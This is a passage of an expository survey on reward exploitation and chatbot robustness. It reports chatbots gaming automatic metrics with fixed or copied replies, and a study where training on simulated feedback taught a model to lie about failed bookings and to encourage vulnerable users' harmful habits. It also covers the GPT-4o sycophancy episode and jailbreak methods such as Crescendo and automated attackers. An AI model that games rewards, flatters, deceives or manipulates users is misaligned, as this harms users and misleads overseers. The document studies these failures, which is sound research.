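Like reward models, automatic dialogue metrics take a conversation and a candidate reply and return a quality score, which saves the cost of asking people. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, tested six metrics by using each as the reward in training Blenderbot with reinforcement learning.

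They repeated this on three conversation datasets: DailyDialog, Empathetic Dialogues and PersonaChat. For each of the 18 combinations of metric and dataset, they did ten training runs of 7,500 updates and examined the run with the highest score. In 13 combinations, the chatbot had settled on one fixed reply, whatever the user said, though in a few of these it gave that reply less consistently. With the metric ATT on DailyDialog, for instance, the most common reply made up 55% of the answers. In three other combinations, the chatbot copied parts of the conversation back, sometimes changing "you" to "I", and in the remaining two it filled a template with words from the conversation.

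The table gives the scores on DailyDialog. USR full combines the two metrics above it, and BlenderLM is the score from Blender's own language model.

| Metric | Ordinary Blenderbot | Human replies | Copied conversation | Habit learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR retrieval | 0.440 | 0.928 | 0.998 | 0.998 (copying) |
| USR masked language model | 0.426 | 0.409 | 0.811 | 0.505 (fixed reply) |
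| USR full | 4.951 | 7.904 | 9.429 | 7.091 (template) |
| ATT | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.435 (fixed reply) |
| MAUDE | 0.664 | 0.898 | 0.921 | 0.985 (fixed reply) |
| BlenderLM | 0.096 | 0.183 | 0.233 | 0.239 (fixed reply) |

The reply that earned 0.985 from MAUDE was "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?"

Only ATT scored copied replies below human ones on all three datasets. MAUDE did so on two, but only slightly, with copied replies scoring 0.935 against 0.942 for human replies on one and 0.898 against 0.951 on the other. However, ATT gave a jumble of exclamation marks, asterisks and broken phrases roughly 700 times the human score on DailyDialog. On PersonaChat, it gave a similar jumble 0.813 and human replies 0.0024.

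On both datasets where the chatbot learned a template, copying the conversation would have scored well above human replies on USR full. The chatbot didn't learn this exploit in training, and the template it did learn scored below human replies, which made USR full look fairly robust. One failed attempt to exploit a reward is therefore weak evidence that no exploit exists.

On five of the six metrics for DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues, the paper reports the same scores for humans as for a chatbot that retrieves ready-made replies, down to the last printed digit. This may be a copying error. The PersonaChat scores don't match in this way, and they lead to the same conclusion.

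These metrics agreed respectably with human ratings, which is the usual test. Crowdworkers rated replies by several chatbots and people to 100 conversations from each dataset, and the retrieval version of USR had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.61 with their ratings. The correlations were this high even though the metric gave near-perfect scores to copied text, probably because few of the rated replies were copies.

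Some loss of variety was to be expected, because the training objective included the metric's score but no KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues showed that without this penalty, even a perfect reward would leave a chatbot with one reply per context. That reply would at least suit the context, whereas asking everyone about their car would score highly only under a faulty reward.

### How over-optimisation develops

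Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of replies changes as a model learns to exploit errors in its reward. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judgement. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels to imitate it. Finally, they steered a GPT-3 model toward high scores from the smaller models and checked its replies with the gold model.

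Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the unsteered model. The gain in the gold score closely followed

best-of-n sampling: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d),

where a and b are positive constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. The constant a reflects the early benefit of steering, and b how quickly the errors take over. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and is gone at twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning it takes about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak to lose the whole gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite.

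Larger reward models and more training data both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from steering than one with 1.2 billion, but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same change in score, so knowing a safe KL limit for one method is little help in choosing one for the other.

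Methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score. Correcting for reply length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

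The true reward often rises and then falls, but not always. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every reply by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so choosing by its scores does no harm. The paper cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the kinds of reply that steering makes more common.

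Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Their theory treats the true rewards of possible replies as random draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons can involve at most 2M replies, and the best of 2M draws lies about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. No method of learning from the comparisons can beat that limit, because they contain no information about any other reply. The KL divergence, K, sets a separate limit of √(2K) standard deviations, and the lower of the two applies. Steering much further than K ≈ log M therefore adds risk without raising the achievable gain, and doubling the useful KL divergence requires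 roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

The researchers tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They chose among up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gain followed √log M closely, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 for noise-free labels (1 would be a perfect fit). With the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted almost equally well, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992, so the main finding is that more data helps slowly. The pattern held even when noise changed a third of the labels. The researchers have not yet tested it with human preferences or by training a chatbot.

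In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) estimate two numbers, A and B, from a small set of replies that several people have rated. They predict that steering to a KL divergence of K will change the human rating by A√K + B·K. A measures how well the score used for steering agrees with the raters, and a negative B means the gain is starting to level off. On several datasets, this formula predicted the ratings of other replies better than using A alone. When they trained a language model instead of reweighting existing replies, the gain, measured with a reward model, was about half what the idealised calculation would give.

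The method covers only gentle steering. Choi and colleagues checked it up to a KL divergence of 0.10, and even choosing the better of two replies can reach 0.19. A developer can use the method to help decide whether to begin steering toward a score, but not to find where the decline will start.

### Can the KL penalty prevent exploitation?

In the Lisbon example, the nonsense does little harm as long as the chatbot stays close to the base model, which is the main reason for using the penalty. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so training with a penalty was no better than stopping early without one. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with an ordinary reward model, training with the penalty produced a much better model than training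 without it. The two findings may be compatible, since a developer who uses neither a penalty nor early stopping has nothing to keep the model near the peak gold score.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is named after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. The paper treats the score as the sum of a reply's true value and an error, and examines how often the base model's replies have very large errors. It proves that if the distribution of scores is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct), a model can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

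The proof constructs a model that gives a few extreme replies slightly more often than the base model does. To raise the average score by at least 5, the new model can give replies that score above t with probability 5/t and leave the relative frequencies of all other replies unchanged. The table compares the resulting KL divergence for a heavy tail, where the base model's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and a light tail, where that probability is e^(−t).

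| Threshold t | Share of extreme replies | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.49 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.01 | 5.0 |

The KL divergence stays near 5 with the light tail, because higher scores are so rare, but shrinks toward zero with the heavy tail. The model in the bottom row behaves like the base model 1,999 times out of 2,000, so its replies are no more useful on average, but its score is at least 5 higher. The exact solution from the first section also fails with the heavy tail, because the sum Z in its denominator is infinite for every β.

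This result holds even if the error depends on the true value, but it requires the score to depend only on the finished text, as it usually does in RLHF. Usefulness falls back to the base model's level only if the true value is light-tailed. The result also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed β would more likely raise the score and the KL divergence together, which might still improve the replies. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting β to hold the KL divergence near a target, because the model can then raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme.

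A second theorem supports using the penalty when the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. Under these conditions, weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit.

Real reward models look light-tailed so far. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were close to a normal distribution, as were the small model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Random samples seldom contain extreme cases, so the researchers also used a program to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 to the KL divergence and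 only about 0.02 to the average score. A better search might find a more exploitable sequence, and two reward models are a small sample.

If the errors are light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error depends on the true value. In one of their examples, mediocre replies get large random errors, while very good and very bad ones get accurate scores. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still go to mediocre replies with large positive errors. Selecting hard for a high score therefore brings the average true value back to the base model's. A reward model could easily have this pattern if annotators agree about the extremes and disagree about the rest.

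Exploitation can also change the tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence. Some of its experiments use deliberately heavy-tailed rewards, and others attack the reward model through the choice of tokens. KL averages the logarithm of π/π₀ over the steered model's replies, whereas the Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of the average, so a few very large ratios count for much more. In the heavy-tailed column of the table above, the Rényi divergence would rise from 7.8 to 12.4 while KL falls from 0.49 to 0.01. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the score finite for tails that fall like exp(−t^θ) with θ below 1. In both kinds of experiment, higher-order Rényi penalties limited the growth of the tails and kept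 the score closer to the true reward than KL did.

### Learning to win users' approval

User approval can be the wrong reward even when it is recorded perfectly, because people sometimes approve of replies that harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate users and give the equivalent of a thumbs up or down. After each round of conversations, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to make approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

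The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble. In therapy-style conversations, users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, and the chatbot learned to give it. When a booking failed out of the user's sight, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks when someone was undecided about a risky action, and to agree with political views however extreme. The original model had safety training and rarely behaved this way, except in some of the conversations about risky actions, but a few rounds of training changed this. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar behaviour.

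Because it is unrealistic to assume that every user rewards harmful encouragement, the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so. These users' background information suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while other users seemed independent. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to the vulnerable 2% and appropriate advice to everyone else. It still did this when the researchers removed the explicit description of the vulnerable users as gullible.

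Behaviour of this kind is hard to see in averages. A change that adds 20 to the KL divergence in 2% of conversations adds only 0.4 to the average, so a developer watching the average could miss it. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity also failed to detect it. Scores often barely moved even when all users rewarded harmful replies, and when only 2% of users did, scores were the same as before training.

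Two attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations but improved safety test scores, which could give developers false confidence. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, this led the chatbot to stop lying about bookings and instead discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect.

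The main weakness is that the users were simulated, and the researchers decided what those users would reward. They also admit that the setup for risky actions was unrealistic. They reply that only a small minority of users need to give such feedback for the danger to arise. Liu and colleagues provide some support for this, as they found users in real conversations praising assistants for going along with improper requests. It is still unclear how reliably a chatbot could identify such users from ordinary conversation.

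OpenAI had a related failure with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and by the 27th had changed the model's standing instructions in response. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

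OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account published on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

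This is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it includes no published figures or test that removed one change at a time. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a plausible cause, since users may favour agreeable replies, but the assessment doesn't show how much of the problem they caused.

The account gives more detail on why the company's checks missed the problem. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't test for sycophancy, and the other automated tests and a small user trial went well. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that the update had added as a reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to pass it. OpenAI released the update based on these results and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's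 behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

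## Does the steering hold against hostile users?

A reward can fail because training drives the chatbot toward replies that the reward mistakenly scores highly. A hostile user can't change the reward or the chatbot's parameters, but can cause a different problem by trying new contexts until the chatbot gives a bad reply.

The exact solution from the first section shows why this is a problem even when the reward is correct. If a safe reply earns Δ more reward than an unsafe one, steering multiplies the odds of the unsafe reply by exp(−Δ/β) in every context. But the base model's odds vary widely between contexts, as in this example with Δ = 2.

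| Context | Unsafe replies, base model | Steered, β = 1 | Steered, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 1% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| Rude user | 36% | 7% | 1% |
| Carefully designed attack | 95% | 72% | 26% |

A user can therefore cancel out the steering by making the base model likely enough to misbehave. The example is also favorable to the steering, because it assumes that the reward model still detects unsafe replies in a context unlike its training data.

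### BlenderBot 3 in public

BlenderBot 3 went online on 5 August 2022. Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations from its first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if the website's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. About a quarter of the conversations (60,128) were adversarial. Crowdworkers then rated samples of messages from both groups.

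| Crowdworkers' rating | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| User's message inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Chatbot's message inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |
| Chatbot's message nonsensical | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| Chatbot's message off topic | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Chatbot's message good | 85.5% | 77.2% |

The chatbot was inappropriate about four times as often in adversarial conversations as in standard ones, though still far less often than the users were. Adversarial conversations contained about 13 chatbot messages each, so a rate of 2.4% meant roughly one inappropriate reply for every three conversations, compared with one for every 14 or 15 standard conversations.

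Xu and colleagues admit that the 5% threshold is fairly arbitrary. With a 1% threshold, nearly half of the conversations count as adversarial, but the gap remains, at 0.3% against 1.8%. These figures describe the whole system rather than the language model alone, because the safety classifier had already replaced replies it recognized as unsafe.

How much hostility a chatbot receives depends partly on how its makers present it. Before the official launch, Meta tried the system on a small group of users who came through advertisements, and they were much less hostile than later users. After the launch and the press coverage that followed, many people wanted to talk about Meta, its chief executive and divisive politics. In the fantasy game LIGHT, where players earn points for staying in character, most users behaved well. The 2.4% figure might have been quite different if the same model had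 been used on another website.

### The Cringe loss

To train BlenderBot 3x on these conversations, Xu and colleagues needed a way to learn from bad replies as well as good ones. They used a method that Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, had introduced a few months earlier. Good replies train the model in the usual way, by imitation. For a bad reply, the training program does the following at each token:

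1. The model reads the context and the reply up to that point, and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Higher logits mean higher probabilities.
2. The program takes the k tokens with the highest scores, leaving out the one that the bad reply actually used, and draws one of them at random. More probable tokens are more likely to come up.
3. Training raises the score of the drawn token, s⁺, relative to the score of the bad reply's token, s⁻, by lowering log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺)).

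The total loss is the imitation loss plus α times this one, where α sets how much the bad examples count.

Suppose the bad reply's next token is an insult with a score of 3, and the program draws a polite word with a score of 2. The loss is log(1 + e) ≈ 1.31. Once training lowers the insult's score to 0, the loss is log(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.13, and training pushes the two scores about a sixth as hard as before. The method therefore changes the model little once the model scores the alternative higher.

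An older method, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of an unwanted token, but some of that probability can go to other unwanted tokens. The Cringe loss avoids this by taking a replacement token from the model's own predictions. Adolphs and colleagues point out that this works only if the model is already good enough to predict a reasonable one. The Cringe loss also treats every token of a bad reply as bad, including words such as "the".

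Training can continue in rounds. In each round, the model writes new replies to the training contexts, a classifier labels them good or bad, and the model trains again on the enlarged collection. The classifier works as a reward model, but there is no KL penalty, so only the continued imitation of good replies keeps the model close to normal conversation.

Adolphs and colleagues tested the method on a 400-million-parameter Blender model, using the same kind of toxic Wikipedia discussion comments as the earlier tests of Director. The share of safe replies rose from 59.4% to 94.5% after one round of training, and to 99.9% after further training on the model's own replies. Unlikelihood training reached 86.7%, and their own version of Director reached 95.2%. After training with the method, the Blender model's replies in ordinary conversation shared slightly more words with human replies than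 before.

These numbers are promising, but the test resembled the training. The classifier that judged the final replies had also labelled the model's replies during training, and the test comments came from the same collection as some of the training data. A different automatic judge, Google's Perspective API, also rated the Cringe model better, so the improvement wasn't just a matter of fooling one classifier. In another experiment, on general conversation, the extra training raised word overlap with human replies from 17.5 to 18.0 on familiar topics but lowered it from 18.4 to 17.8 on new ones. Adolphs and colleagues think this may be overfitting.

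### Better replies that were no safer

Xu and colleagues first tried the Cringe loss on a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3. To create training labels for the website's chatbot messages, they used a reward model that predicted whether crowdworkers would call a message good. It rated 83.3% of the original model's new replies as good, compared with 90.4% after one round of training and 94.5% after a second. The 94.5% figure comes from the results table, but the paper's text repeats 90.4% for the second round.

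A model trained on a score can be expected to raise it, but other measures support a real improvement, at least in ordinary use. Word overlap with experts' replies rose, and crowdworkers approved of more of the full-size model's replies after each of its three training rounds, though only in contexts the team had judged safe.

To test the small models in hostile conversations, the researchers had them reply to contexts from the website at four levels. Level 0 contexts came from conversations with no flagged messages, levels 1 and 2 from conversations with at least 1% flagged, and level 3 from conversations with at least 5% flagged. The table shows the share of replies that the updated safety classifier labeled safe. These replies did not go through the extra filter that the public website used.

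| Model | Reward score | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3% | 98.2% | 90.0% | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Trained with the reward model | 90.4% | 97.8% | 90.2% | 79.6% | 59.8% |

The training that improved ordinary replies did not improve safety. At level 3 safety was slightly worse, though this may be chance. All the safety figures are multiples of 0.2, which would fit 500 replies per level. If so, the drop at level 3 is 22 replies, and two samples of 500 could easily differ by that much by chance.

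Xu and colleagues offer two explanations. Their reward covered many things besides safety, and the replies it labelled good may still have included unsafe ones. The first explanation fits the data from the website, where only about one in fifteen bad messages was bad because it was inappropriate. A chatbot can score much higher on such a reward by making more sense and staying on topic, and the average score would not show that it still insults people who insult it.

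The levels differ in how their contexts were selected as well as in hostility, however. The researchers picked contexts for levels 0 and 1 in which the reward model had rated BlenderBot 3's original reply good, and contexts for levels 2 and 3 in which it had rated the reply bad. The fall from 90.0% to 79.6% between levels 1 and 2 may therefore be due more to this selection than to what the users said. The selection also makes the original model look worse at levels 2 and 3 than it would on a random sample of hostile conversations. The comparison between the two models is fairer, because both replied to contexts chosen in the same way.

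### Teaching the chatbot to change the subject

The researchers then added training specifically for safety. They used the updated safety classifier to find unsafe replies in the website's data and tried several ways of learning from them.

The simplest method added the unsafe replies as bad examples for the Cringe loss. In the other methods, the researchers replaced each unsafe reply with a canned one, "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?", and trained the chatbot to imitate it. A more varied version used several templates and inserted a name or subject from the user's last message. Finally, the researchers added counterexamples, in which a canned reply followed a harmless message, and used the Cringe loss to discourage those replies.

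| Added to the reward-trained model | Reward score | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.4% | 97.8% | 90.2% | 79.6% | 59.8% |
| Unsafe replies as bad examples | 71.3% | 98.0% | 90.4% | 79.4% | 64.8% |
| One canned reply | 39.7% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Varied canned replies | 87.7% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Varied replies and counterexamples | 90.4% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
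| All of the above except the single canned reply | 88.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Training on bad examples alone often made the chatbot incoherent, because it learned what to avoid but not what to say instead. Training it to give a single canned reply made it almost perfectly safe but nearly useless, because it gave that reply to harmless messages too. Varying the reply fixed most of this problem, and adding the counterexamples fixed the rest. With both changes, the chatbot was at least 99.6% safe at every level, and its reward score was as high as before the safety training.

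This is the best evidence from the Blender years that training can make a chatbot robust to hostile users without making it worse for other users. It also suggests that a general reward for good conversation isn't enough by itself. Specific examples of how to respond in hostile contexts, and of where not to respond that way, changed the result.

### How much the 99.6% proves

The same safety classifier identified the unsafe replies to replace with canned ones for training, and then graded the new chatbot. A polite request to change the subject is almost certain to pass, so the score mainly shows that the chatbot learned to make that request in the kinds of places where the classifier had flagged replies as unsafe.

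Retraining had brought the classifier's F1 score to 98 on familiar messages from the website but lowered it to 79 on deliberately tricky ones. A chatbot can therefore be rated safe while still making the kind of disguised hostile remark that the classifier tends to miss.

The training and test contexts came from the same website and the same few months. People who visited it in late 2022 probably tried similar provocations, many of them about Meta and politics, so the test is weak evidence of how the model would respond to users who try different ones. Even for the website's users, if there were 500 replies at each level, 99.6% safe means two unsafe replies, and the true failure rate could be above 1%. At a failure rate of 0.4%, someone who made a hundred independent attempts would have about a one in three chance of getting at least one unsafe reply.

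A canned reply also probably doesn't serve the user. Crowdworkers rated 45.5% of users' messages in adversarial conversations as good, so many of these users also said reasonable things. A person who is angry because something bad has happened gets the same deflection as a troll. Inserting the subject of the user's message into the template could make this worse by suggesting that a religion or a nationality is the problem. The canned reply gets a full safety score in all these cases. The reward score might reflect some of these problems, but it covers messages from the website in general, most of which came from standard conversations. Adolphs and colleagues give an example of a related problem from their safest model. It responds to an obscene message by saying it is sorry the user feels that way, then adds, "Do you have any pets? I have a cat."

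The near-perfect scores come from the experiments with canned replies, which involved only the small model, not the full-size BlenderBot 3x. Xu and colleagues trained the large model in three rounds with the Cringe loss. They used the new safety classifier to help label its examples and threw out supposedly good examples from users who had written unsafe messages. In safe contexts, inappropriate replies from the large model fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. When the team put it on the public website, users marked 0.07% of its messages inappropriate, compared with 0.15% for BlenderBot 3. The comparison covered only 957 conversations, so those percentages represent a handful of messages.

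### A reward for safety alone

If a general reward failed because safety was a small part of it, a reward that measures only safety should do better. Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser trained the 90-million-parameter Blender model with such a reward in *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

The researchers started with comments from the political board of the internet forum 4chan and kept 1.5 million that seemed likely to provoke the chatbot. The original model gave toxic replies to about 15.4% of them. The researchers then trained the model to imitate conversations in which someone answers offensive remarks constructively, but this alone lowered the figure only to 14.1%.

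The reward was +1 for a reply judged non-toxic and −1 for a toxic one. Two existing detectors checked each reply by itself, one mainly for open insults and the other for veiled ones. If they found nothing, a third detector, built by the researchers, read the reply together with the conversation to catch cases where the chatbot simply agreed with something hateful. This third check matters because more than half of the original model's toxic replies counted as toxic only in context. The researchers then used PPO to train the model to increase the reward, with the usual KL penalty.

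| Training | Provoking inputs in the training data | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | 23.9% |
| Reward, most likely token each time | 20% | 10.9% |
| Reward, most likely token each time | 50% | 5.9% |
| Reward, tokens drawn at random | 20% | 4.9% |

All three rewarded versions were much less toxic than the unrewarded one. Raising the share of provoking inputs from 20% to 50% nearly halved the remaining toxicity, as expected from an objective that averages over the training prompts. Drawing tokens at random helped even more, probably because the model tried a wider range of replies and could learn from them. Automatic scores for grammar and coherence rose slightly.

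But training cut the odds of a toxic reply by a factor of only about six, far less than the exact solution predicts. The two rewards differ by 2 and the KL penalty had a weight of 0.2, so if that weight stayed fixed, the odds should have been multiplied by exp(−Δ/β) = e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000.

The best results came after 10 to 20 training passes. With more training, the chatbot's replies depended less and less on what the user said, and it kept saying that it didn't know what the user was talking about. These requests for clarification are safe, grammatical and in some sense coherent, so none of the automatic scores would penalize them much.

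Villate-Castillo and colleagues also measured the result with the same detectors that supplied the reward, and they took the test and training inputs from the same forum. Their detector for toxicity in context was right about 87% of the time on its test data, so a toxicity rate as low as 4.9% is close to the limit of what it can measure.

### Automated search for weaknesses

All these tests used hostile messages that people had already written. A program can also search for new ones, and these need not look hostile. In *Automatically Exposing Problems with Neural Dialog Models*, Yu and Sagae (2021) left Blenderbot unchanged and trained a second system to write the user's messages. They trained it with the objective from the first section, a reward minus a KL penalty. The system earned the reward when a classifier judged Blenderbot's answer unsafe, and the penalty kept its messages natural.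 In one version, it also lost reward if its own message was unsafe.

People then judged about 150 exchanges for each version.

| Messages from | Unsafe messages | Unsafe replies | Quality of messages, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blenderbot talking to itself | 16.5% | 9.2% | 3.98 |
| Attacker rewarded for unsafe replies | 23.7% | 22.4% | 3.53 |
| Same, with a penalty for unsafe messages | 17.1% | 26.3% | 3.88 |

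With the penalty, the attacker's messages were hardly more offensive than BlenderBot's own, but unsafe replies nearly tripled. This is a serious problem for tests that define hostility by the number of flagged messages. Many of these conversations might have been classed as level 0 in BlenderBot 3x's test, and at that level even the untrained model seemed about 98% safe.

The same approach raised the share of replies in which Blenderbot contradicted itself from 12.6% to 28.1%. In that experiment, the attacker had trained on the conversations it was tested on, though without seeing the correct answers. Hand-picked attempts by people reached 65.3%. Training the attacker for longer made its messages more effective but less coherent and less varied, because it had begun to exploit its reward too.

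A second automated test shows how much the result depends on the messages. Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023), in *No Offense Taken*, had another language model write questions for BlenderBot in six ways. A classifier labelled 1.67% of BlenderBot's replies offensive with the first set of questions and 68.91% with the last, which came from a model trained by reinforcement learning. But 83% of the questions in the last set contained the same sexual word, so the higher figure mostly reflects how BlenderBot handles one topic. A high rate of offensive replies shows that a chatbot has a weakness, but not how many weaknesses it has.

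Both tests used Blender models without any reward training, so they show what steering has to overcome, not whether it succeeds. Yu and Sagae's result is still relevant to steered models, because there is no particular reason to expect a defence learned mainly from rude messages to work against polite ones.

### Current models under attack

Most of BlenderBot's hostile users were rude or curious. Recent research focuses on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a safety-trained model do something it should refuse. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. Giving a harmful answer is a different failure from making an offensive remark, so the newer percentages can't be compared with the BlenderBot figures to show progress or decline.

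*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) compares an aligned (safety-trained) model with an unaligned one. It also tests two defences that need no retraining. One processes the prompt before it reaches the model. The other adjusts token scores during decoding, much like the methods in the third section, but uses the model's internal representation of refusal instead of a reward model.

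| Attack success rate | Without the defence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt defence, aligned model | 36% | 28% |
| Prompt defence, unaligned model | 60% | 55% |
| Token steering, aligned model | 38.5% | 31.5% |
| Token steering, unaligned model | 52.0% | 29.5% |

Every model with a defence resisted attacks better than the same model without one, but still failed in more than a quarter of attempts. Token steering cut successful attacks by 43% on the unaligned model but only 18% on the aligned model, which left the two about equally vulnerable. Steering and safety training seem to stop many of the same attacks, so a developer who uses both can't expect the full benefit of each.

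A persistent user would reduce the benefit further. If three attempts were independent, at least one would succeed against the aligned model 77% of the time without steering and 68% with it. These figures are probably too high, because repeated attempts at the same request are not really independent, but the gap would tend to narrow in any case.

Lin and Zhang's gradient-guided method offers some encouragement for decoding with a true reward model. It beat best-of-64 sampling by a wider margin on harmful requests under attack than on ordinary ones.

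Resistance to one attack is a poor guide to resistance to another. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested a range of jailbreaks on eight models from seven families and found that each had its own weak points. Disguising the wording of a request made attacks 4.4 times as successful against Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Two combined attacks made success 4.1 times as common against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, when it reasoned at length before answering. These multiples don't show how often the attacks succeeded, since a rise from 2% to 9% and one from 20% to 88% are both roughly 4.4-fold. Still, a developer who had tested only plain requests would have badly underestimated the risk. Another type of attack interferes with how the reply begins, and one version weakened safety in every model tested with it.

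We can't isolate the effect of a reward by comparing models from different developers, because the models also differ in size, data and other training. The small comparisons on Blender are still the cleanest ones of the same model before and after reward training.

Attacks spread over several turns are harder to stop. *Crescendo*, by Russinovich and colleagues, starts with an innocent subject and moves toward a harmful one in small steps. According to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), it succeeded more than 70% of the time, and defences that check one turn at a time have difficulty detecting it because each message seems harmless. That figure comes from the models its inventors tested, and newer ones may resist it better. The same paper reports that the latest models have improved against an older single-turn attack, while large-scale tests by Scale AI found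 that people could still get past defences over several turns.

The reward methods described so far are poorly suited to handling this, since most of them score one reply at a time. Every step can earn a good score, and each accepted reply joins the context and makes the next step seem more natural. In the opening example, this would mean the user gradually moving the conversation from the first row of the table to the last. A reward model that reads the whole conversation could in principle detect this drift, but only if its training data included conversations that went wrong this way.

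All these success rates also depend on who decides whether an attack has succeeded. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares how different automatic judges interpret the same answers from models under attack, and warns that the measured strength of a defence depends on how success is defined and detected. For example, suppose a judge catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and a defence reduces the true success rate from 10% to 2%. The measured rate will fall from 12.5% to 6.5%, so a defence that stops four in five otherwise successful attacks will appear to stop about half. If the defence instead teaches the model to give harmful answers in a form the judge misses, the measured rate will fall while the true rate stays the same.

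## Does it hold on unfamiliar but innocent inputs?

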